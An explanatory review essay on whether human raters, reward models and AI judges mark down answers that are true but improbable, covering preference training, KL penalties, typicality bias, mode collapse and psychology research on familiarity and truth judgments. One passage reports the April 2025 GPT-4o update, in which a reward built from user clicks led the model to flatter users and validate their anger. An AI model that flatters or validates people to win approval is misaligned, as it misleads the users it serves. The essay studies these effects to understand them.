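# Do evaluators and reward models penalize answers that are true but rare?

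## How a true answer can be improbable, and how models are graded

Developers train and test AI models by grading their outputs. The grader can be a person paid to compare two answers (a rater), a reward model trained to predict raters' preferences, a language model prompted to grade answers (an AI judge), a verifier such as a proof checker, or a detector that sorts authentic material from fakes. Only the verifier can determine by computation whether an answer is true, so the others rely partly on how likely it seems.

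Favoring answers that seem likely usually works, because they are right more often. It can fail on rare truths, which are correct answers that had a low probability before anyone considered the specific evidence for them, such as a correct diagnosis of a one-in-ten-thousand disease. If graders mark such answers down by more than the odds justify, and developers then train models on the grades, the models could learn to give the usual answer in the cases where it is wrong. Few experiments have tested this directly, and much of the related research measures style or variety rather than truth.

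### From pretrained model to released model

A language model is first pretrained, which means that a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large amount of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Verma (2026) gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the later stages of training. The model may respond with "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

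Rare facts are at a disadvantage even before a grader scores any answers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the reasons. The expected amount by which a fact changes the network during training is proportional to how often it appears in the training text, so a fact that appears twice has a weak effect that later updates easily overwrite. The model can often do better on average by guessing something generic. For example, it might guess that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant, even when the question is about a particular person who wasn't.

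In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. This turns a model that continues text into one that answers prompts. People or other models choose the example answers, but nothing scores the model's own attempts at this stage.

That starts with preference training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes as canonical the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices under this formula:

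P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When answers A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that a rater is equally likely to pick either, and when A scores 2 points higher, it predicts that the rater will pick A about 88% of the time. The formula has no term for truth, so the reward model learns from whatever led raters to choose A. That teaches it something about accuracy if they chose A because it was accurate, but it learns to favor familiar-sounding answers if they chose A for its familiarity.

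The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Pushed too far, this yields answers that score well and aren't good, so developers add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the output distribution of a reference model (normally the model as it stood before this stage). The optimizer maximizes

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

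and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the preference pairs directly. The raters' tastes get in either way.

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often have an AI judge compare answers instead. The judge is a language model that receives grading instructions, the question and two answers, and returns a verdict. For open-ended tasks, the judge may work from a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this method, in which the rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, the judge assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into one reward.

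In a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier checks whether a math answer matches the correct one or code passes its tests. Verma points out that flattery doesn't work on a program, but the program can still check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

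Commercial labs publish little of this in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI published all of it for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on another 100 billion tokens heavy on math, code and question answering, followed by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The larger model took about 47 days to reach a finished base model and about 9 more days for the remaining stages. Lambert describes more elaborate recipes from 2026, in which labs train separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model. The same kinds of graders still supply the rewards.

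A last round of grading decides which version is released. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that candidate models at the time went through test datasets, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks OpenAI counted. Detectors are mostly used outside this process. Schools, platforms and newsrooms run them on finished essays and pictures, where the error that matters is the false positive, an authentic item labeled fake.

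### Typicality, base rate, calibration, mode collapse

These four terms are easy to run together.

Typicality is how probable a text is under a pretrained language model, measured by its log-likelihood (the sum or average of the log probabilities of its tokens). "The cat sat on the mat" is more typical than "The cat sat on the barometer." In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) define typicality bias as giving a higher score to the more typical of two equally good outputs. They found this bias in human ratings, even among answers that raters had marked equally correct.

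A base rate is how often something is true in the relevant population, regardless of the evidence about any particular case. If 3 in 100 of the invoices a company receives are fraudulent, the base rate of fraud is 3%.

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and outcomes. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Whether graders reward a model for being calibrated depends on how they score confident errors and admissions of doubt.

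Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs narrow to a few high-probability answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, they got California and Texas over and over. The lack of variety is a real loss for some uses, but both answers are correct, so this isn't a case of a model preferring a falsehood.

### When doubt is warranted

Bayes' rule gives the amount of doubt that a rare claim deserves. In its odds form:

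odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Take a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. The odds before any evidence are 1 to 9,999. A patient has symptoms that are 500 times likelier under this disease than under the alternatives, which sounds close to decisive. But 500 to 9,999 is about 1 to 20, a probability of roughly 5%. Now a test comes back with a result 100 times likelier under the disease. The odds go up a hundredfold, to about 5 to 1, or 83%. (Multiplying like this assumes the test is as accurate in people with the symptoms as in people without them.)

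It may be easier to see with heads to count. Suppose half of the sick have the symptoms, against 1 in 1,000 of everybody else, and that the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 0.9% of the rest. In a population of a million:

| Evidence so far | People with the disease | People without it | Probability of the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Symptoms | 50 | about 1,000 | about 5% |
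| Symptoms and positive test | 45 | about 9 | about 83% |

A grader who sees only the symptoms is right to give the rare diagnosis a low score, even for the 50 people who turn out to have the disease. In those cases the grader marks down a true answer but makes no mistake in reasoning, because the symptoms don't distinguish those 50 people from the other 1,000. A grader who refused on principle to penalize rare diagnoses would approve the diagnosis for all 1,050 people and be wrong about 20 times for each time it was right.

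Once the test result is known, a score of 5% is an error, because the grader has ignored evidence and marked down an answer that is probably true. A grader can also consider all the evidence and still go wrong by counting rarity twice. Suppose it correctly works out the 5-to-1 odds, which already account for the disease's rarity, and then divides them by 9,999 because the disease is rare. The diagnosis ends up at about 0.05%. Typicality bias could have a similar but milder effect if a grader judges two answers equally correct and then marks down the less familiar one.

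So we can infer very little from a low mark for a true but rare answer until we know what evidence the grader had. Bias is the part of the penalty that the base rate and that evidence can't explain.

### Three questions for any grader

To test whether a grader scores rare truths lower than common ones, a study has to compare answers that are equally correct. Unusual answers are wrong more often than usual ones, so even a fair grader will give them lower marks on average. A study that pools right and wrong answers will therefore find an apparent penalty whether or not the grader is biased.

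**Is the penalty larger than base rates warrant?** A grader can fail the fixed-correctness comparison and still have judged reasonably, like the one who saw only symptoms, because graders don't know which answers are true when they score them. To tell whether the penalty is too large, a researcher needs an estimate of the base rate and a record of the evidence the grader could see. Both are sometimes available in medicine, but rarely for ratings of chatbot answers.

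**Does training on the grade change what the model says?** A biased grade and a changed model are separate findings, and the training objective shows why. If the optimizer did its job perfectly, the trained model's probability for each answer would be proportional to

(reference model's probability) × e^(reward / β)

This known result, which Zhang and colleagues use in their derivation, has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model in place of the base rate and the reward in place of the evidence. Two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If the reference model gives a true answer odds of 1 to 9,999 against a false one, the true answer needs a reward about 9.2β higher to become equally likely. A completely fair grader that scores true answers modestly higher could therefore still leave a rare true answer improbable.

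The evidence is mixed on how closely a model's behavior follows the grades it is trained on. The subtitle of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes post-training as "robust to erroneous rewards", but random errors should be easier to tolerate than errors that consistently favor familiar answers. In contrast, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests that flawed rewards can change behavior. OpenAI had made several changes, including adding a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, although its offline test results had generally looked good. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later. The company judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift.

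A model's answers can also narrow without a biased grader. Verma trained a model with rewards from a program that checked its answers, and found that first-attempt accuracy rose about two points while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell about three. Badhe and colleagues add that the usual ways of sampling text cut off the least probable tokens, which often include the correct token for an obscure fact. Showing that the grader caused the narrowing therefore requires comparing the model's answers before and after training, preferably alongside a run with a different grader.

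### Rare wording and rare facts

A text can be atypical because it describes a rare event or because its wording is unusual. "A meteorite hit a woman in Alabama in 1954" describes a rare event in plain words. "Domestic felines are much given to slumber" is an odd way to say that cats sleep a lot. Typicality is a property of the text and reflects both kinds of rarity, so a study that relies on it can't easily separate them.

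*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows that wording alone can make a model rank a right answer below a wrong one. Asked which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". With the right answer respelled as "U.S. of A.", the model gave "Canada" the higher probability. This happens because a model divides a fixed amount of probability among all possible strings, and most of the right answer's share goes to its common spellings.

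Their remedy was to divide an answer's probability given the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:", so that the score reflects how much the question raised the answer's probability. This roughly separates the likelihood ratio from the base rate. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, rose from 33.2% to 58.0%. But discarding the prior can also lower accuracy, which fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy half of the ARC science exam.

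A sentence's content also affects the probability a model gives it. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested language models on pairs of sentences, one describing a possible event and the other an impossible one. The models were worse at giving the possible sentence the higher probability when the key word in the impossible one was more typical, more frequent, or more closely related to the rest of the sentence.

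What people write about also differs from what happens. People leave out the obvious and discuss the remarkable, so text underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains. In an example from *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022), news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. A grader that scores typical text higher could in principle favor the rarer event. How far this distorts current models is less clear. Frequency in text does correlate with plausibility, according to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026). *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) concluded from questions about the typical colors of objects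 that very large models overcome some of the distortion.

A finding that raters or reward models favor high-likelihood text combines the effects of phrasing, word frequency and content. To isolate the effect of content, an experimenter would need pairs of true statements in equally plain words, one surprising and one expected, and would have to give graders the same evidence for both.

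## Human preference ratings that favor familiar text

The most careful evidence that raters favor familiar text comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues controlled for accuracy by collecting 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They then checked whether the more typical response in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

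It did. They measured typicality as a response's average log-likelihood per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Then they fitted the formula that developers use to train reward models, with typicality in place of the learned score:

P(A gets the higher helpfulness score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (typicality of A − typicality of B)))

The weight α would be zero if typicality made no difference. It was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A response that is more typical than its rival by one standard deviation of the typicality gaps between paired responses wins about 59% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues fitted all 28,283 same-prompt pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was a little lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

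Most preference datasets have no separate correctness score. For four of these, the team could only count how often the preferred response was also the one a base model rated as likelier, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset and five smaller base models. The two matched 54% to 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. That is weak evidence of bias, because fair raters would also exceed 50% if good answers tend to be likelier. Larger base models gave higher rates, but this could happen with or without rater bias, because a larger model has learned more and should assign correct text a higher probability. One of the four datasets also contains GPT-4's choices instead of people's, and AI judges favor predictable text too, according to research reviewed in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026).

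### Is typical text simply better?

The HelpSteer test depends on accurate correctness scores, which people also assigned. Zhang and colleagues cite research on processing fluency, which found that people judge easily read text to be truer. If this affected the correctness scores, an odd response was probably more accurate than a typical one with the same score. The odd response was still rated less helpful, so α would understate the bias toward typical text.

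Coarse scores can bias α in the opposite direction. Two responses with the same score can still differ in accuracy, and if the more typical one is usually a bit more accurate, α partly measures accuracy. Without expert scores for the same pairs, it's hard to tell which error is larger.

Helpfulness also covers more than correctness. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites earlier findings that improbable text is often incoherent, and that generated text is worse when its likelihood is very high or very low. A response can be atypical because it rambles or garbles a sentence, and a rater who marks it down for that isn't showing a bias against unfamiliar text. The regression adjusts for correctness but not for clarity or length. Some of α probably reflects a reasonable preference for readable prose, though the data don't show how much.

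The matched pairs also include ties at every correctness score, so two equally wrong responses count as much as two right ones. Log-likelihood doesn't separate odd phrasing from odd content. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that raters tend to give typical text higher helpfulness scores when they see no difference in correctness. It doesn't show that they mark down a surprising fact stated in plain words.

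### How biased ratings sharpen a model's output

Zhang and colleagues next worked out what such a bias would do in training. They assume that the reward has two parts:

reward = true utility + α × log p

Here p is the reference model's probability for the answer, and true utility is everything the raters ought to value, correctness included. In the earlier formula for a perfectly optimized model, each answer's probability is proportional to p × e^(reward / β). With the two-part reward, that becomes

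p × e^(true utility / β) × e^((α / β) × log p)

The last factor is just another way to write p^(α / β), so the whole expression simplifies to

p^γ × e^(true utility / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

If raters have no bias toward familiar text, α is 0 and γ is 1. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which has the same effect as lowering the model's sampling temperature and shifts probability toward the most likely answers. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes or poems, the bias consistently favors the more familiar ones.

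As an example of a rare truth, the table uses a question whose true answer is 12 times less likely under the reference model than a typical wrong one, with α = 0.57. "Utility lead" is how much more useful the true answer must be than the wrong one before the trained model gives the true answer more often.

| β | γ | Odds of the truth if both answers are equally useful | Utility lead needed, unbiased raters | Utility lead needed, biased raters |
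|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | about 1 to 49 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | about 1 to 200 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | about 1 to 17 million | 0.25 | 1.7 |

At β = 1, unbiased raters would choose the truth over the falsehood about 92% of the time if its utility lead is 2.5, and 98% of the time if the lead is 3.9. So the bias matters most for errors that raters catch often but not almost every time.

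The required lead equals (α + β) × ln 12, which explains the pattern in the last two columns. Weakening the KL penalty reduces the reference model's contribution to this lead but not the raters'. At β = 0.1, most of the required lead comes from the raters' bias. That setting is realistic, since *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports that the open models Zephyr and Tulu 3 were both trained with it in DPO.

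These figures are illustrative rather than predictive. The weight of 0.57 comes from one set of helpfulness ratings, and another reward model would have its own scale. Real training also stops well short of the optimum.

A bigger problem is that the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, while the HelpSteer fit used the average per token. The two are equal for a one-token answer, but for a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only 0.0057 on the total. Then γ is about 1.006 at β = 1 and 1.06 at β = 0.1, and odds of 1 to 12 get no worse than 1 to 14. If the measured bias carries over to short factual answers, it could matter a great deal there. It would hardly sharpen the distribution among long answers of similar length.

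### Narrowing without biased raters

In an earlier paper, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) started from the view that a model's outputs should match people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model should recommend apples 70% of the time. They showed that training with a KL penalty misses this target even when the raters are unbiased and the reward model captures their preferences perfectly.

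This happens because, in the same formula, the trained model's odds at β = 1 are the reference model's odds times the raters' odds. Suppose raters prefer a rare answer to a common one by 3 to 1, and the reference model gives the rare one odds of 1 to 12. The trained model's odds are then 3 to 12, so it gives the rare answer only 20% of the time, even though most raters prefer it.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives an answer almost no probability and the preferences of people who favor it have almost no effect on the trained model. To check how common such lopsided probabilities are, they drew pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response in the pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They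 suspect that length is partly responsible, because a longer response's probability is the product of more token probabilities.

Equal rewards leave the odds between answers unchanged, which explains why a rare answer stays rare but not why a trained model would be narrower than the model it started from. Narrowing requires the rewards to differ, but a small difference is enough. Xiao and colleagues describe raters who prefer one answer by 51% to 49%. With no KL penalty, the optimal model gives the majority's answer every time. With a penalty, if the two answers start out equally likely, the majority's answer gets about 60% of the probability when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1 and 98% when it is 0.01.

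*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. This sounds like the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues claim because they measure how far the model has moved from people's preferences, while the 2026 paper measures how much variety it has lost. A KL penalty can move the model further from those preferences while helping to preserve variety.

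Xiao and colleagues also tried a remedy that rewards the model for spreading its probability across responses instead of penalizing it for diverging from the reference model. In their main comparison, this cut the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But the practical version keeps the KL penalty for any response that the reference model gives a probability below a cutoff, because the model may otherwise produce gibberish. The rarest true answers would also fall below the cutoff, so the remedy wouldn't help them.

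### Which training stage narrows the outputs

If raters' taste were the main cause of mode collapse, most of the narrowing should happen during preference training, since nobody scores the model's answers during supervised fine-tuning. The evidence is mixed, and much of it points to supervised fine-tuning.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy after every stage. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. One line of models, Think, learns from about 2.3 million reasoning traces that two teacher models wrote. It lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and only 4% more in DPO. The Instruct line, with more varied sources, lost 38% and then 23%. Both lines finished with a little over a third of the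 original diversity. (The Instruct line starts from the fine-tuned Think model, so its 38% is what remained missing after a partial recovery.)

Liu reached a different conclusion, which attributes the loss of variety to DPO. Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped similar answers into clusters. In the Zephyr family, the share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one cluster rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. But those percentages are only 3 and 8 questions, and the average number of clusters fell by about the same amount at both stages.

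Zhang and colleagues' own results also don't fit well with their emphasis on preference data. On a poem-writing task with Tulu 3, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so the larger drop came before any preference training.

The table gives all these results as changes relative to the base model's diversity, but the studies measured diversity differently. Liu counted clusters, and the others measured distances in meaning.

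| Source | Model and task | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tulu 3 70B, poems | −54% | −22% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | −62% | −4% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | −38% | −23% |
| Liu | Zephyr 7B, factual questions | −7% | −7% |
| Liu | Tulu 3 8B, factual questions | −5% | +3% (includes reinforcement learning) |

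Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's output. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, argue that the narrowing comes from narrow training data, which a model reproduces more closely the better it learns. In their experiments, a model's stories became less varied as it fitted the fine-tuning data more closely and as the number of examples grew. Among the released models they compared, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger post-trained models mostly wrote less varied ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity toward a target, depending on the model and the dataset.

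This evidence doesn't rule out human raters' preferences as a cause. The teacher models that produced Olmo's fine-tuning data had themselves been post-trained, so they may have passed on human preferences indirectly. Training the same model twice, on preference pairs with and without the bias toward typical text, and comparing the outputs would settle the question, but no one has done this. For now, typicality bias is a plausible contributor to mode collapse, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the central cause.

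Some of the diversity that models lose in post-training comes from removing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much on six tasks with checkable answers, by measuring diversity again among correct outputs only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, narrowing among correct solutions accounted for less than 10% of the lost diversity, and the rest came from removing wrong ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 57% to 64% of the loss on math problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. A third line of Olmo models, which skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

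### Ten answers that agree

The figure in this literature that seems most relevant to truth comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt people and models into common misconceptions. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) write that 40% to 79% of its questions produce a single cluster of answers after alignment (these later training stages). The figure sounds alarming because a model that gives only one answer to such a question could be stuck on the misconception.

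Liu's range of 40% to 79% comes from grouping the same answers in two ways, not from differences between models. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 questions. Grouping them by shared pairs of characters gave 40%, and grouping them by similarity of meaning, which a separate model measured, gave 79%.

Both numbers depend heavily on the setup. Liu capped the answers at 40 tokens, and short answers look more alike. In a check on 50 questions, the share with a single cluster under character matching fell from 32% to 10% when the cap rose to 100 tokens, and to 8% at 200. The cutoff for calling two answers similar matters even more. On 200 questions, the meaning-based figure ranged from 95.5% with a loose cutoff to 18% with a strict one. (Elsewhere the paper lists rates that rise as the cutoff gets stricter, which can't be right for the same set of answers.)

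The 79% figure is particularly doubtful. Liu repeated the meaning-based grouping on 50 questions with two different similarity models. With both models, most questions had a single cluster, but the cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated between the two (0.03). This looks more like a sign that the method can't identify which questions have collapsed than the independent confirmation Liu takes it to be.

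There is still a real effect. With the same character-matching method, 28.5% of 200 questions had a single cluster in the aligned version of Qwen3-14B, compared with 1.0% in its base model. Other aligned models ranged from 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B to 0.5% for Tulu 3, so a figure from one setup shouldn't be generalized to all aligned models.

Liu doesn't report accuracy separately for questions with one cluster, so we can't tell how often the agreed answers were right. Over all 790 questions, an AI judge marked 54.6% of the model's answers correct, but the judge was a small model that matched TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time.

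When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a single-cluster question, the model correctly answered all ten times that they pass through harmlessly. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, it alternated between the famous misquotation, "The British are coming!", and the less familiar historical wording about the Regulars. Some of the unanimous answers must have been wrong, though. Liu found that the model's uncertainty about individual tokens separated right from wrong answers within the single-cluster group slightly better than chance, which requires the group to contain both.

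Karouzos and colleagues offer the clearest sign of harm. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common of 16 answers gave lower accuracy than taking a single answer for every model they tested. They attribute this to models settling on the misconception that the question was written to test. When a model's most common answer is wrong, voting over more answers makes that answer more likely to be chosen.

This still doesn't show that raters are responsible. A misconception that is common in pretraining text can be a model's most likely answer before anyone rates its outputs. To connect it to preference training, researchers would have to pick questions that a base model sometimes answers correctly and check whether training on ratings makes those correct answers rarer. The published results don't include that comparison.

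### Rarer answers that survive training

A model that gives a narrow range of answers may still be able to produce others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a prompting method they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, for example, with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. To get unusual responses, the user can ask only for those with probabilities below, say, 10%.

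The method recovers much of the lost variety without retraining. On the Tulu 3 poem task, diversity after DPO was around 30% with the method, about two-thirds of the base model's level, while ordinary prompting kept less than a quarter of that level. Zhang and colleagues also asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities were close to the relative frequencies of the states' names in a large pretraining corpus, so the model can describe a distribution that it doesn't reproduce when asked for one state at a time.

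The same thing happens in fiction on a larger scale. Language models keep giving their characters the same few names, such as Elara and Elias. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories using several strategies. In one, the model wrote the story with blanks for the names and then proposed sets of names with probabilities. This strategy cut the chance that two characters share a name by 89% on average. Banning the overused names worked badly because the models began overusing other names, many of them not attested as real names.

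Prompting does not seem to recover all of the base models' variety. Springer and colleagues asked post-trained models for several different stories at once, a simpler method than verbalized sampling. This made the stories more varied, but still less varied than those from the base models.

These results are encouraging but limited for answers that are true but rare. Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on 40 factual questions, and it produced a wider range of right answers while nearly all its answers were still correct. But each question had at least 20 right answers, like the request to name a US state. If a question has only one right answer, a list of five different candidates contains at least four wrong ones. The true answer may be on the list with a low probability, and someone would still need evidence from outside the list to pick it.

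## People judging whether surprising claims are true

Preference ratings record only which answer someone liked better, so they can't show whether people mistake truths for errors. Psychologists test this more directly by showing people real news headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers have found false, and asking how accurate each one is.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles on such experiments, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. On average, participants rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference.

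People rating headlines erred slightly towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay compared how far ratings of true headlines fell below the top of the scale with how far ratings of false headlines rose above the bottom. The gap was larger for true headlines by 0.32 standard deviations. Before weighting by sample size, true headlines averaged 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 and false ones averaged 0.36, so ratings were off by 0.40 for true headlines and 0.36 for false ones.

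This lean towards doubt depends on the scale used and on where the false headlines come from. It was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale and almost zero in those with a seven-point scale. Most researchers took the false headlines from fact-checking sites, which may favor blatant falsehoods that are easy to reject. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief.

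The experiments may also make people suspicious. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review, describes two experiments in which half of the headlines were real, but participants marked only 44.6% of all headlines as real in one and 40% in the other. The review suggests that people doubt headlines more when the setting alerts them to possible fakes.

A larger problem for studying rare truths is that nobody chose the true headlines for being surprising. The meta-analysis measures doubt about true news in general, most of which may be ordinary.

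### How much of the doubt comes from implausibility

Pfänder and Altay cite research showing that false news tends to be more novel and surprising than true news. Surprise is therefore a useful warning sign, but a reader who relies on it will sometimes doubt a surprising headline that is true. Measuring this error would require an experiment using only true headlines that vary in plausibility.

The closest thing to a measure of implausibility in the meta-analysis is political fit. Fourteen of the papers compared headlines that suited a participant's politics (congenial) with headlines that didn't (uncongenial). The lean towards doubt was 0.58 standard deviations for uncongenial headlines and −0.20 for congenial ones, a lean towards belief that was not clearly different from zero. People told true from false about equally well in both cases, so they seem to have lowered their ratings of all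 uncongenial headlines, including true ones. Political fit is only a rough stand-in for implausibility, because people can dislike a claim without finding it improbable.

Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes five experiments, with nearly 5,500 participants, in which Reed Orchinik of MIT and colleagues directly varied plausibility. For one, they wrote 300 headlines with low, moderate or high implausibility, and each participant rated 60. People who saw many outlandish headlines were more likely to believe the less implausible ones. If the same happens with chatbot answers, a rater who has just read several wild answers will be more lenient with one that is only odd.

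Plausibility can also distort what people remember after they have learned the truth. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told participants whether statements were true or false. For plausible statements, participants later remembered the label "true" correctly more often than the label "false".

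None of this evidence quantifies how much of people's doubt about true claims comes from implausibility. The political comparison suggests that expectations could matter a lot, but it can't separate what people expect from what they want to be true.

### Familiarity as a cue to truth

Processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information, is a well-tested psychological explanation for why unfamiliar claims might seem less true. People are more likely to judge a claim true if it is easy to perceive, imagine or recall. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, even printing a claim in a more readable color contrast can have this effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth because the two often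 go together in everyday life.

The illusory truth effect occurs when repetition makes a statement more fluent, or easier to process. In a typical experiment, participants read a set of statements, later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones, and tend to rate the repeated ones as truer. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Other research they review found that the effect persists when people are paid for accuracy or have the relevant knowledge.

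Experiments on repetition come close to holding correctness fixed. The experimenters decide which statements to repeat, so repeated statements are no more likely to be true than new ones, and their higher truth ratings can't be a fair response to evidence. A true statement that someone reads for the first time doesn't get this boost. But repetition makes a statement more familiar without changing how probable its content was to begin with, so the effect shows a bias against unfamiliar claims rather than improbable ones.

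The two kinds of rarity may interact. Ye and colleagues note that repetition hasn't reliably raised belief in extremely implausible statements. Bowes and Fazio's *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (2026) cites experiments in which it raised belief even in highly implausible ones. Hassan and Barber showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with repetition.

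The gap in ratings between familiar and unfamiliar news looks larger outside the laboratory. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent headlines to 110 people's phones for two weeks, including some that GPT-4 had altered to contain false information. People rated news 1.08 points higher on a five-point scale if they had already heard about it, about the same as the gap between true and false news. Some of this difference is justified, because hearing a story from a second source is evidence for it.

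### When truths or targets are scarce

People also respond to how common true statements are. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports three studies in which either 30% or 70% of the statements were true. The table shows the share of true statements that participants judged true when they didn't already know the answer.

| Study | New statements, 70% true | New statements, 30% true | Repeated statements, 30% true |
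|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 42.2% | 52.6% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 51.6% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 62.4% | 47.9% | 52.0% |

When truths were scarce, people recognized fewer of them, by 6 to 15 percentage points. Repetition made up some or all of the difference.

The base rate justified even more doubt than participants showed, so the drop should not be read as a bias against rare truths. If 30% of the unknown statements were true, calling all of them false would have been right 70% of the time. Participants' accuracy on new statements was 58% to 60%, calculated from the shares of true and false statements they accepted. They accepted too many statements given that they could barely tell true ones from false ones.

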